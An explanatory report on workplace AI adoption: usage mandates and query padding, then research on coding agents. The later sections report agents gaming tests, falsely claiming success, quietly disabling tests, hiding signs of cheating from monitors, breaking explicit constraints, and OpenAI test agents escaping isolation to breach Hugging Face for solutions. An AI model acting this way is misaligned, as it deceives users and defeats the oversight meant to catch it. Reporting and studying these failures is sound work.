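Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, while people use AI assistants at work for months. In that time, they may learn where a tool goes wrong, as Shah's students had begun to, or they may stop checking. The experiments also showed participants far more errors than a good product would. Dratsch's radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases, and the doctors in Pakistan saw one in three of six. People may watch a tool less closely when its errors are rare.

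The stakes were also low, because the cases were imaginary. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which the researchers compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with those of doctors who didn't. They found no systematic difference, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers hadn't planted any errors, so the trial doesn't show that the doctors would have caught one. Real clinics also have pressures that a 75-minute exercise lacks. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the trial in Pakistan, lists long shifts and reduced vigilance among the factors that could make doctors accept AI recommendations uncritically.

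AI models also improve faster than researchers can publish. METR's estimate for its returning developers went from a slowdown to a probable speed-up in under a year. Results about planted errors should stay valid for longer, because they measure how people respond to wrong advice, not how often the advice is wrong. But a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot than the ones researchers plant.

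Nearly everyone in these experiments could decide how much to use AI. The developers in METR's study could ignore the tools even on tasks where they were allowed to use them, and the doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. None of them had a manager tracking how often they used it.

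## Employer mandates and the meaning of usage figures

Many people use AI at work because of a usage mandate, which is an employer's requirement, target or incentive to use AI tools. A mandate gives workers a reason to use a tool even if they find it useless, so heavy use under a mandate is weaker evidence that they think the tool is worth using despite its mistakes.

The headline figures don't separate voluntary use from required use. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), for example, reports that ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, generated seven times as much text in March 2026 as in June 2025. Workers may have found more uses for it, or their managers may have pushed them to use it more. Longer answers would also raise the total.

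### What employers have asked for

In March 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, sent staff a memo calling effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify". According to Fortune (2025), teams that wanted to hire first had to show why AI couldn't do the work.

Other employers attached rewards and penalties to AI use, according to a Financial Times article in The Irish Times. Microsoft made AI use mandatory for its developers and a core measure in their appraisals. The consultancy Accenture tied senior staff's promotion prospects to their use of its AI tools. Amazon set targets for most of its developers, and in 2026 it began posting usage figures on internal leader boards.

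Shoosmiths, a London law firm, offered its staff a £1 million bonus if together they sent one million prompts to Microsoft's Copilot assistant within a year. The 1,200 staff reached the target four months early, averaging roughly 100 prompts per person per month. The firm asked them to use Copilot for tasks such as research and drafting emails, and not for what it called the practice of law. Its chief executive said that otherwise "we were less concerned about what they did with it".

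### A target of 200 queries a month

Outsiders can rarely read what employees type to meet such a target. A large Chinese medical-device company let Gong, Hou and colleagues do so for *When Less Is More* (2026). They had the text and time of every query that about 5,000 sales, research, support and administrative staff sent to the company's AI assistant between March and December 2025.

The assistant searched technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Yet only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month. On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all employees to send at least 200 queries a month, which is nine or ten every working day. Anyone who missed the target would get a warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated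 failures.

Despite the threat of a fine, only 59.1% of employees had used the assistant even once by the end of June.

Those who did use it tended to stop once they had sent the 200 queries the company asked for. Among employees with any use in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. People who ask questions only as they arise would have widely varying monthly totals, so this spike at exactly 200, which economists call bunching, suggests that many were watching the running count on their screens. They also sent more queries as the month ended. Each working day accounted for about 3% of the month's queries early in the month and 7% to 8% in the last few days.

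Gong and colleagues classed 31% of the queries as repeated or off-task. A repeated query had exactly the same wording as one the employee had already sent that month, so changing a single word avoided the label. A language model decided which queries were off-task, and its labels agreed well with those of human raters on a sample of 1,000. Repetition was concentrated near the monthly deadline and fell once the company lowered the target, though some of the repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer.

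### How the staggered cut identifies the effect

After three months, branches told headquarters that 200 queries took too much time. In July headquarters lowered the target to 100 without looking at what people were typing. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as a new rule while others waited for written instructions. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched to the new target in July and eight more between August and December. The other 15 kept enforcing the old target all year.

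This muddle gave the researchers something close to an experiment, because they could compare branches that had switched to the lower target with branches still on the old one in the same months. Comparing a branch only before and after its switch wouldn't be enough, since use might have changed anyway, perhaps with the holidays or as the novelty wore off. Suppose average use falls from 110 queries to 75 in a branch that switches, and from 110 to 105 in branches that don't. Five of the 35 lost queries would probably have been lost anyway, so the lower target accounts for the other 30. Gong and colleagues made this kind of comparison, called difference-in-differences, across all the branches and months, and adjusted for lasting differences between employees.

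The method assumes that use would have moved in parallel across branches if none had switched. This would be wrong if, for example, some branches switched early because their staff were already losing interest. The researchers found no sign of that. Before the switch, use followed similar trends in branches that switched and branches that didn't, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier use predicted when it would switch. The spike also stayed at 200 in each branch until that branch adopted the new target, so employees don't seem to have heard about the change elsewhere and relaxed early.

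The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30% of the average. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for 26 of those 29. Other work-related queries fell by fewer than three, which could be chance, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 14 to a rise of 7, so the study can't rule out some loss of useful work.

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
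| Sent exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
| Went more than 10% over the target | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

*Behaviour under each target at the medical-device company. The first two rows are shares of monthly totals, leaving out employees who sent no queries that month.*

People who had finished at least one month close to 200 queries cut back the most, by about 59 queries a month. About 20 of those 59 were work-related and not repeated, so some of the queries that looked like real work were probably padding too. Everyone else's total use hardly changed, but they replaced about 13 repeated or off-task queries a month with about 14 work-related ones. Even employees who had tried the assistant before it was required cut their use by about 53 queries a month, which suggests that some of them had also been padding their numbers.

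The researchers could measure individual performance only for sales staff, whose monthly sales rose by about 7% under the lower target. This estimate covers more than 500 people in eight branches, with a confidence interval of about 1% to 15%. Gong and colleagues suggest that the sales staff wasted less time on the quota, used the assistant for better purposes or did less catching up at the end of the month, but they can't tell which. Saved time alone doesn't seem to be enough to explain the rise. If a query takes two minutes, sending 30 fewer a month saves an hour, which is well under 1% of a full-time job, so an effect near the bottom of the range is easier to believe.

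Employees had mostly stopped making queries that had never been much use to them. Even so, someone who followed only the query count would have seen AI use fall by 30% and might have concluded that employees were losing interest in the tool.

### How common padding is

In a 2026 survey of developers by Atlassian, an Australian company that makes software for development teams, 41% said they sometimes used AI more than necessary because they felt they were expected to (Gupta, 2026, *AI Coding Tools Speed Up Work But Fuel 'Performative Productivity' Crisis*). Six in ten said their employer treated AI use as a measure of productivity (ITPro, *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’*).

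"Sometimes" is broad enough that a developer who sends one pointless prompt a month could truthfully agree. Suppose the 41% use AI as much as their colleagues do, and 31% of their use is padding, as at the medical-device company. Padding would then make up about 13% of all use, which would distort the figures but not explain most of them. The share could be higher, because some of the other 59% may not have wanted to admit to padding.

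Managers often can't distinguish the real benefits of AI use from mere activity. IT Masters Mag reports that only 42% of the 405 technology and development leaders surveyed said they had the right metrics to do so. Yet 64% of leaders associated more AI use with better outcomes, according to Gupta. A leader who counts prompts as productivity would see that association whether or not the prompts were useful.

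The survey's most quoted result is that the share of developers saving at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to about 25% in 2026. IT Masters Mag warns that the sample changed from 3,500 developers and managers in six countries to 1,560 respondents, and that Atlassian's conclusions favour the formal adoption of AI. Still, 87% of developers said AI helped them deliver work faster, so most of those who feel pressure to use it probably also benefit from it.

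### A target for output

An employer can also set a target for the work itself, which employees can't meet by sending pointless prompts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company under a "2×" mandate. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

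The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Little changed at the time of the announcement, but output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from company-wide trends that the researchers couldn't break down further. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the estimated gain varies a good deal with the statistical method.

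The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that the developers weren't inflating their counts by splitting work into smaller pieces. This isn't decisive, since an AI tool may simply write longer code. The researchers also found that new features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole, and that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. They acknowledge that none of these checks measures the value of the added code.

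Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. Part of the increase in spending must reflect a change of tools, because the company dropped Cursor during that time. But anyone who used spending to measure the benefit of AI would still have greatly overestimated it.

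Human review also declined. The company's total pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled much of the gap. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse didn't rise, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet.

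The earlier model of the user's choice helps explain why this could happen. Under a target for merged changes, developers get credit for finishing changes but not for catching errors. Even if all the added output was real work, the target could lead them to rely more on code that no person had read closely.

### The reversal in 2026

Technology workers called the competition to use as much AI as possible "tokenmaxxing". AI companies measure and bill usage in tokens, which are pieces of text roughly the size of a word fragment. In the first half of 2026, several companies that had encouraged the competition changed course.

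Amazon took down its leaderboards after the Financial Times reported in May that some workers were automating non-essential tasks to climb the rankings. A senior vice-president asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to The Irish Times. Meta's chief technology officer had told employees much the same in April, according to the newsletter The State of AI, citing The Information. In June Meta said it would soon limit AI use because of an "exponential increase" in costs, according to The Star's *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (2026).

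Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding in about four months, then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month for each tool. The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’* says Microsoft found that some of its engineers were spending $500 to $2,000 a month on Claude Code alone. Quartz (2026) lists Microsoft, Uber and Meta among the companies that have moved to cap, redirect or scrutinise their AI spending.

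Cost is a better explanation for these companies' pullback than the tools' mistakes. Vendors were switching from flat subscriptions to charging by the token. Under token pricing, a leader board that rewards pointless prompts adds to the employer's bill as well as wasting workers' time. If the companies had pulled back because the tools made too many mistakes, that would be the kind of market discipline the optimists expect.

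The limits also look like responses to cost. A company worried about errors could ban AI from risky work or require more review, but Uber's cap applies whether or not the code works. The cap is also generous. Willison (2026) calculates that an engineer who reached the maximum on two tools would spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's software engineers in the United States. Some companies now send simple queries to cheaper models, which saves money but may well produce more errors.

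Cost and unreliability are partly linked, though, because an agent that fails and tries again uses tokens each time, and a manager facing a large bill will ask what the money bought. One systems engineer told the Financial Times that his workplace's campaign to adopt AI had led to errors that took a long time to repair. If the tools had needed less correction, Uber might have raised its budget instead of capping it. Errors could have made companies less willing to pay, but these accounts don't show how much.

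The reversal was also less widespread than the headlines suggest. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) spoke to more than 50 corporate customers for *TokenBudgeting*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They concluded that the stories about Meta and Uber were overstated and came from poor incentives that they didn't find at other organisations, though AI budgets had become normal. They met some of these customers at an AI conference, so their sample probably included few companies that were giving up on AI. The data company Databricks still had an unlimited AI budget for its engineers. Nvidia's chief executive said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens a year, though Nvidia benefits from heavy use because it sells the chips that process tokens.

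### The case for mandates

A mandate can help people through a period in which a useful tool makes them slower. In a memo quoted by The American Bazaar (2025), Lütke argued that using AI well is a skill people learn by "using it a lot". Suppose a worker's first 20 tasks with AI each take 15 minutes longer than by hand, and every later task takes 11 minutes less. The worker loses five hours before gaining anything, and needs another 28 tasks to make up the loss. Someone with a deadline might sensibly give up after three tasks, even if continuing would save time overall within a few months.

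The medical-device company's experience fits this argument. Few employees tried its assistant in the first month it was available, but most did after the company ordered them to use it. The order reached every branch on the same day, so Gong and colleagues can't say how many employees would have started anyway. They also caution that a first query is only an experiment. But after the company lowered its usage target, a quarter of active users' monthly totals were more than 10% above the requirement. Some of these people might never have learned that the assistant was useful if they hadn't been required to try it, while others may have kept to the old target out of habit.

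The results from He and colleagues are also consistent with a learning period. The estimated gain was about 50% three months after a developer started using AI, and close to 100% after nine months. A developer who gave up after the first few weeks would have missed most of it. But the models also improved during those months, and productive developers may have used AI more because they had more work to do, so practice may not explain the whole increase.

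Whether a mandate teaches people anything useful depends on what it rewards. Employees who send 200 queries a month without reading the replies don't learn to spot wrong answers. AllianceBernstein, an asset manager, instead asks its staff how often they challenged or overrode the AI and whether they were right. Shoosmiths will base its next bonus on training qualifications. Both incentives are harder to meet with meaningless queries, and AllianceBernstein's at least encourages staff to check the AI's answers.

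### How far usage counts as consent

Usage figures are evidence of consent when people could easily have done without the tool. An employee who sends 200 queries because the company requires 200 reveals less about whether the tool is worth its errors than one who sends 150 when only 100 are required. But looking for use above the requirement misses some willing users. An employee who would happily send 120 queries looks the same as a reluctant colleague when both must send 200.

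Employer pressure seems to inflate usage figures more than it explains why people use AI, so it would be a mistake to attribute most heavy use to mandates. Nobody required the developers in METR's second trial to use AI, yet many refused to work without it. Taylor and Spence also chose to keep using Claude Code despite their complaints.

Mandates have a larger effect on who can put pressure on the vendor. At a company, the employer pays for the tool, but the workers find its mistakes. If workers are free to ignore a bad tool, their employer can see that they aren't using it and may cancel the contract. Under a mandate, workers who stop using it risk a fine or a poor appraisal, so they have to complain instead, to a manager who may be seeing usage rise. Complaints can work. The medical-device company halved its target after hearing them, but they were about how long the queries took, and the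 company didn't examine the queries before deciding.

A company could run a cleaner test by training everyone, dropping the target in some randomly chosen branches and checking who there was still using the tool six months later. Their use would be much better evidence of consent than a total collected while the company was threatening to fine people.

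## Coding agents that game tests or report false success

A company that trains a coding agent to pass tests can get work that only looks finished, as can an employer who rewards employees for finished changes.

Suppose a shop wants a program that charges £4 for delivery on orders under £50 and nothing on larger ones. Two tests check that it charges £4 on a £20 order and nothing on a £60 order. An agent could write the rule as the shop described it, or it could write a program that charges £4 only if the order is exactly £20. Both versions pass both tests, but the second charges nothing for delivery on a £30 order.

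Training can encourage the second version. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on whether the tests pass, both versions get full marks. Suppose the model makes 100 attempts at a task, of which 30 solve it properly, 10 game the tests and 60 fail. Training then reinforces 40 attempts, a quarter of which are cheats. If a harder task produces 2 proper solutions and 10 cheats, five in six of the reinforced attempts are cheats.

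Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring highly in a way the developers didn't intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) is an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. It traces reward hacking to the use of proxies. Passing tests is a proxy for working code, just as good user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation.

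False success reports may have a similar cause. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* that training may favour answers that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure than working code. This is one possible explanation, which they didn't test.

Customers can also get a faulty program that passes its tests even when the agent hasn't cheated. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, Claude Fable 5.1 built software for laying out web pages. The software passed every test the model could see but sized some elements incorrectly. Only 2 of the visible tests covered that feature, compared with 22 of the hidden ones.

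### How researchers measure test gaming

In 2025 a Claude user complained online that the assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when tests were failing. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) quote this complaint in *ImpossibleBench* and describe a way to measure how readily models game tests. They took tasks from two established sets of programming problems and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the delivery example, they might change a test to require £5 for the £20 order. They told the agents to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that does as it is told must fail the altered tests, so the share of tasks an agent passes is its cheating rate.

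GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on real software projects when one test had a wrong answer, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that gave special answers to the exact cases being tested.

These rates don't show how often agents cheat in everyday work, where most tasks have an honest solution. They also depend heavily on the wording of the instructions.

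| Model and change | Task set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, stricter instructions | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
| o3, stricter instructions | Short problems | Over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, stricter instructions | Real projects | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, stricter instructions | Real projects | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-5, option to stop and ask a person | Real projects | 54% | 9% |
| o3, option to stop and ask a person | Real projects | 49% | 12% |

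*Cheating rates in ImpossibleBench when the tests contradicted each other.*

The loosest instructions were to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but the agent couldn't do both, so some of the "cheating" may have been a guess about which mattered more. That excuse is much weaker when the agent was told to stop and report a bad test, yet GPT-5 still passed more than half of the impossible tasks from real projects.

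Plain requests not to cheat don't always help. Rogero reproduces results from a June 2025 report by METR, the organisation that ran the trials of programmers' productivity. METR found reward hacking 80% of the time, both with its original instructions and after adding "Please do not cheat." When it asked for only the methods the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%.

A year later, METR (2026) could not properly measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR was trying to find the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

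| How METR counts attempts that cheat | Estimated time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, though it notes that the wording of the tasks can affect the rate. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

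A customer who chooses a model by its test scores has a similar problem and less information. If nobody had looked for cheating, Sol's time horizon would have seemed more than twenty times as long as it does under METR's usual method, giving Sol an advantage over models that cheated less.

### False reports in everyday work

Records of real work suggest that false reports are common but usually less dramatic than these examples. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

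They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version. Both agents had done real work, so a developer looking for signs of it would have found some.

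Many false claims by coding agents are minor, such as one agent's report that a to-do list had 14 items when it had 10. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 sessions, and severe attempts to weaken monitoring or review in a similar share. In some sessions, an agent reasoned that it shouldn't disable tests and then quietly did so. At a rate of 2%, a developer who runs ten sessions a week would have about ten severe cases of each kind in a year.

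Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 23% of these episodes. The proportion was higher for command-line agents (27%), which developers tend to give broader tasks, than for agents inside code editors (20%).

All three studies use sessions from SWE-chat, so they overlap. The developers had agreed to make their sessions public, and nearly all the model responses that Tang and colleagues could identify there came from Claude models. The results may not hold for private company projects or other vendors' agents.

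*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found much less misbehaviour. It tested 14 combinations of model and software on small projects that each contained a tempting shortcut. In 12 attempts, most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, though Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. This is good evidence that agents don't cheat at every opportunity, but 12 attempts can easily miss occasional cheating. An agent that cheated 10% of the time would have about a 28% chance of not cheating in any of them.

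On longer projects, an agent's claim to have finished is weak evidence that it succeeded. In Multi-step SWE, agents reported completion without mentioning shortcomings in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. If an agent passes half its steps, such a report raises the chance that it passed a given step from 50% to only 58%.

### What developers do about it

Developers most often stay and add checks. An earlier study of SWE-chat, which Tang and colleagues cite, found that users push back against an agent's output in 41% of turns. In about nine out of ten episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the conversation didn't show whether anyone had solved the problem. Where it showed that the problem had been solved, the agent had fixed it after an objection in 91% of cases and without prompting in 3%. The 3% is low partly because the study counted only problems that a developer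 had objected to.

To sort out a false report in the cases Yang and colleagues traced, users sent an average of 4.3 further messages or groups of messages, and the agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes responding and running tools. The median time was under six minutes, so a few long cases raised the average. These times exclude pauses while the developer read, thought or checked something elsewhere. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of messages during these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. One user rebuilt the program, tried it again and reported that it was still broken, which also gave the agent a test result.

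Asking the agent to test its own work protects less than it seems to. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, the agent's own tests passed at the end of 74% of stages. Only 53% of those stages passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50% for all stages. An agent that misunderstands a request will probably write tests that repeat the mistake.

Limits on what the agent can do may work better. A few of the engineers Bappy and colleagues interviewed set such limits themselves. Xue and colleagues found 120 posts on the Cursor forum about matters such as permissions and blocking destructive commands, and 66% of them were negative. These posts show demand for limits, but not how many developers use them.

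ImpossibleBench provides some evidence on how well restricting agents reduces cheating. When agents could read the tests but not edit them, cheating fell, especially for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. Agents could still cheat by writing code that treated the tests as special cases. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Letting agents stop and ask a person seems a better tradeoff for OpenAI's models, although it reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

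Evidence that developers limit the tasks they give to agents is mostly anecdotal. Spence, for example, prefers his ordinary editor for some jobs. Respondents to Stack Overflow's survey were wary of using AI on live systems, but the survey had no question about whether a bad experience had made them cautious.

Agents can also go beyond a narrow request. In Tang and colleagues' data, the most common problem was breaking an explicit constraint, which agents did in 38% of the episodes. One developer asked for a minimal change to allow empty values in a database column, and the agent expanded it into a migration procedure. Because agents may break such constraints, blocking access to a database is safer than asking an agent not to touch it.

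Some developers consider switching models, but these records don't show how many do. Xue and colleagues found 91 posts comparing Cursor with AI coding assistants such as Copilot and Claude Code, and 12 comparing it with other editors built around AI. Together these were 0.7% of the forum's posts. Negative posts comparing Cursor with other assistants averaged about 1,400 views, among the most of any subject, so more people may think about switching than write about it. Those people may care more about price or convenience than about false reports. Vendors' sales figures would be better evidence that developers had left.

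A developer who stops using an agent may take over one task or give up the tool. Developers said they had taken over in 5.5% of the visible solutions in Tang and colleagues' data, or about 83 cases. This is probably an undercount, because a developer can fix a file without telling the agent. Developers took over most often when the agent had done more than they asked, perhaps because pressing undo is easier than explaining what to reverse.

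Fewer figures exist for people who give up a tool altogether. The share of Cursor forum posts from people who couldn't adopt it, or had stopped using it because of unresolved problems, rose from 1.0% to 5.4% between late 2023 and late 2025. This category includes people who couldn't log in or whose employers wouldn't allow Cursor. Of the 395 posts about agent reliability, 81% were negative, but the researchers didn't report how many of the posters stopped using Cursor.

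Public fault reports leave the same gap. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) counted 14,804 reports for Claude Code and 3,883 for OpenAI's Codex, then focused on closed reports of engineering bugs in the products. It wasn't designed to count complaints about test gaming or find out what the people who complained did afterwards.

Most of the recorded problems are only inconvenient, which may be why few developers seem to stop using the agents. Tang and colleagues classed 90.5% of episodes as only wasting effort or reducing trust. They found only 11 with damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's version history or deleting uncommitted work. But they warn against treating this as evidence that agents are safe, because developers often caught the problems before they spread. If developers supervise less, the same agents could do more damage.

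### Whether later models improved

Models improved in some respects after the early complaints. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhong and colleagues saw less improvement among OpenAI's models. They also report that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.1, which describes the model's safety tests, included an evaluation on impossible tasks. Anthropic was measuring the problem by August 2025, but it didn't disclose how it built or scored those tasks.

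Complaints may have contributed, but vendors also had their own reasons to act. A model that learns to game tests during training may learn less about programming, and its inflated scores make its abilities hard to judge. Rogero reports that Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of the ways its agents could look up answers on GitHub during training, and that the agents then tried other commands to get around the block. Customers benefit when vendors solve such problems, even if none have complained.

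The improvement hasn't been steady. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. In June 2026 Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Looking up a published fix can be good programming, but it defeats the purpose of the benchmark. These results come from different tasks, so they can't be compared directly with ImpossibleBench.

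Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. ImpossibleBench found that they generally did, except for Claude models. Cursor found the same pattern, except for GPT models. Another benchmark, SpecBench, found that more capable models cheated less.

In real sessions, Tang and colleagues found that problems per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreported work made up a growing share of them. False reports per message may still have fallen, because problems overall did. The rise in their share wasn't statistically significant when the researchers analyzed editor-based and command-line agents separately. This is only weak evidence that agents are improving faster at writing code than at describing their work accurately.

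*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 employees of a technology company in May 2025. Their requests for improvements included an assistant that states how confident it is instead of being "confidently incorrect". But 88% said coding assistants made them more productive, so vendors could ignore the request without necessarily losing these users.

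### Cheats that users find and cheats they miss

A developer can allow for false reports that they expect to catch. If 37% of reports contain a bad claim and each bad claim takes 12.7 minutes to sort out, the developer loses an average of just under five minutes per report. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the developer's own thinking time, but also assumes that every bad claim needs as much attention as the ones users challenged. The tool in the earlier example, which saved its user 11 minutes per task, would still be worth using if each task took five minutes longer.

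Developers can't make the same allowance for false reports they never find. The delivery program passes its tests, the agent reports that the work is finished, and the shop later loses £4 on every £30 order. The developer remembers a quick success and may give the agent more freedom next time. When someone notices the loss, they may blame the developer or the shop's original instructions.

Some flaws do get past review. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automatic code checker on bug fixes that agents had written and that projects had accepted after whatever review they required. The checker frequently found code-quality problems. Users wouldn't necessarily notice these problems, and nothing suggests that the agents introduced them deliberately.

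AI reviewers can find more, but they also miss many cases. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the record of its work, and it found 87% of the false or unsupported claims. The same underlying model found only 60% when simply asked to look for them. In ImpossibleBench, Claude models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on tasks from real projects. In one case, the monitor accepted an agent's explanation that it gave the wrong result to keep the program compatible with older code.

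Market pressure may therefore favour the worse product. Imagine two agents that each make ten false reports per hundred tasks. Users catch nine of the first agent's false reports and three of the second's. The first agent attracts three times as many complaints, even though users miss only one of its false reports and seven of the second's. A customer who relies on their own experience will probably prefer the second agent.

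Vendors' attempts to fix this problem could make it worse. Rogero describes research in which penalising models for visible signs of cheating in their written reasoning led some to hide those signs and keep cheating. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour. Fewer complaints about false reports would be a sign of improvement only if independent checks of the agents' work also found fewer false reports.

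## Whether public failures cost vendors customers

Customers can't punish a vendor for a false report they never find. But some failures make the news, and even customers whose own work went well hear about them. These should be the easiest failures for customers to punish.

It is hard to tell whether vendors lose customers over public failures, because comparing customer numbers before and after a failure can mislead. Suppose a vendor's customer base normally grows by 10% a month, and a scandal drives away 5% of its customers. The vendor still ends the month with about 4.5% more customers and can announce record use. In a market that wasn't growing, the same scandal would make its customer numbers fall.

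The difference-in-differences method that Gong and colleagues used on the medical-device company's branches can also be used on vendors, because a rival's growth gives some idea of how the vendor would have grown without the failure. If the vendor's monthly growth drops by six percentage points after a failure and the rival's drops by one, the failure may account for the other five.

The method suits AI vendors less well than it suited those branches. Customers who leave one vendor often go to the other. If two vendors have 100 customers each and 5 switch, the gap between them grows by 10, twice the number the first vendor lost. If the failure makes people wary of AI in general, the rival loses customers too, and the comparison understates the damage. Vendors also keep releasing new models and cutting prices, so the failure is rarely the only thing that changes.

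### Small losses in noisy figures

Ramp, which sells expense-management software, tracks how many businesses pay each AI vendor, using data from more than 70,000 American businesses (*How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*). OpenAI's share rose by 1.5 percentage points in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and Ramp's *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch* (2025) credits the new model. The share fell by one percentage point that November, which Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) attributes to the fading effect of recent advances. A failure that drove away half a percent of the businesses, or about 350, would not stand out among ordinary changes of this size.

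Ramp's measure also counts a business as a customer no matter how little it pays. Many businesses pay several vendors, so they can move most of their work from one to another without changing either vendor's share.

Anthropic gained on OpenAI among businesses in the spring of 2026 despite problems with its service. The newsletter item *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* (2026) says the service had recently degraded because the company was short of computing power. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses rose 3.8 points in April to 34.4%, while OpenAI's fell 2.9 points to 32.3%.

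Anthropic's growth slowed in April. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* puts its share of businesses at 19.5% in January, so it must have gained about 5.5 points a month in February and March. But OpenAI's results worsened more over the same period, as its monthly loss grew from about 0.4 points to 2.9. Anthropic may have lost some sales because of the service problems, but they didn't stop it from taking the lead.

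### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents in an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet, but they got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. This resembles the reward hacking in the previous section, except that it involved breaking into another company's servers.

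Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI said on 21 July the models were its own.

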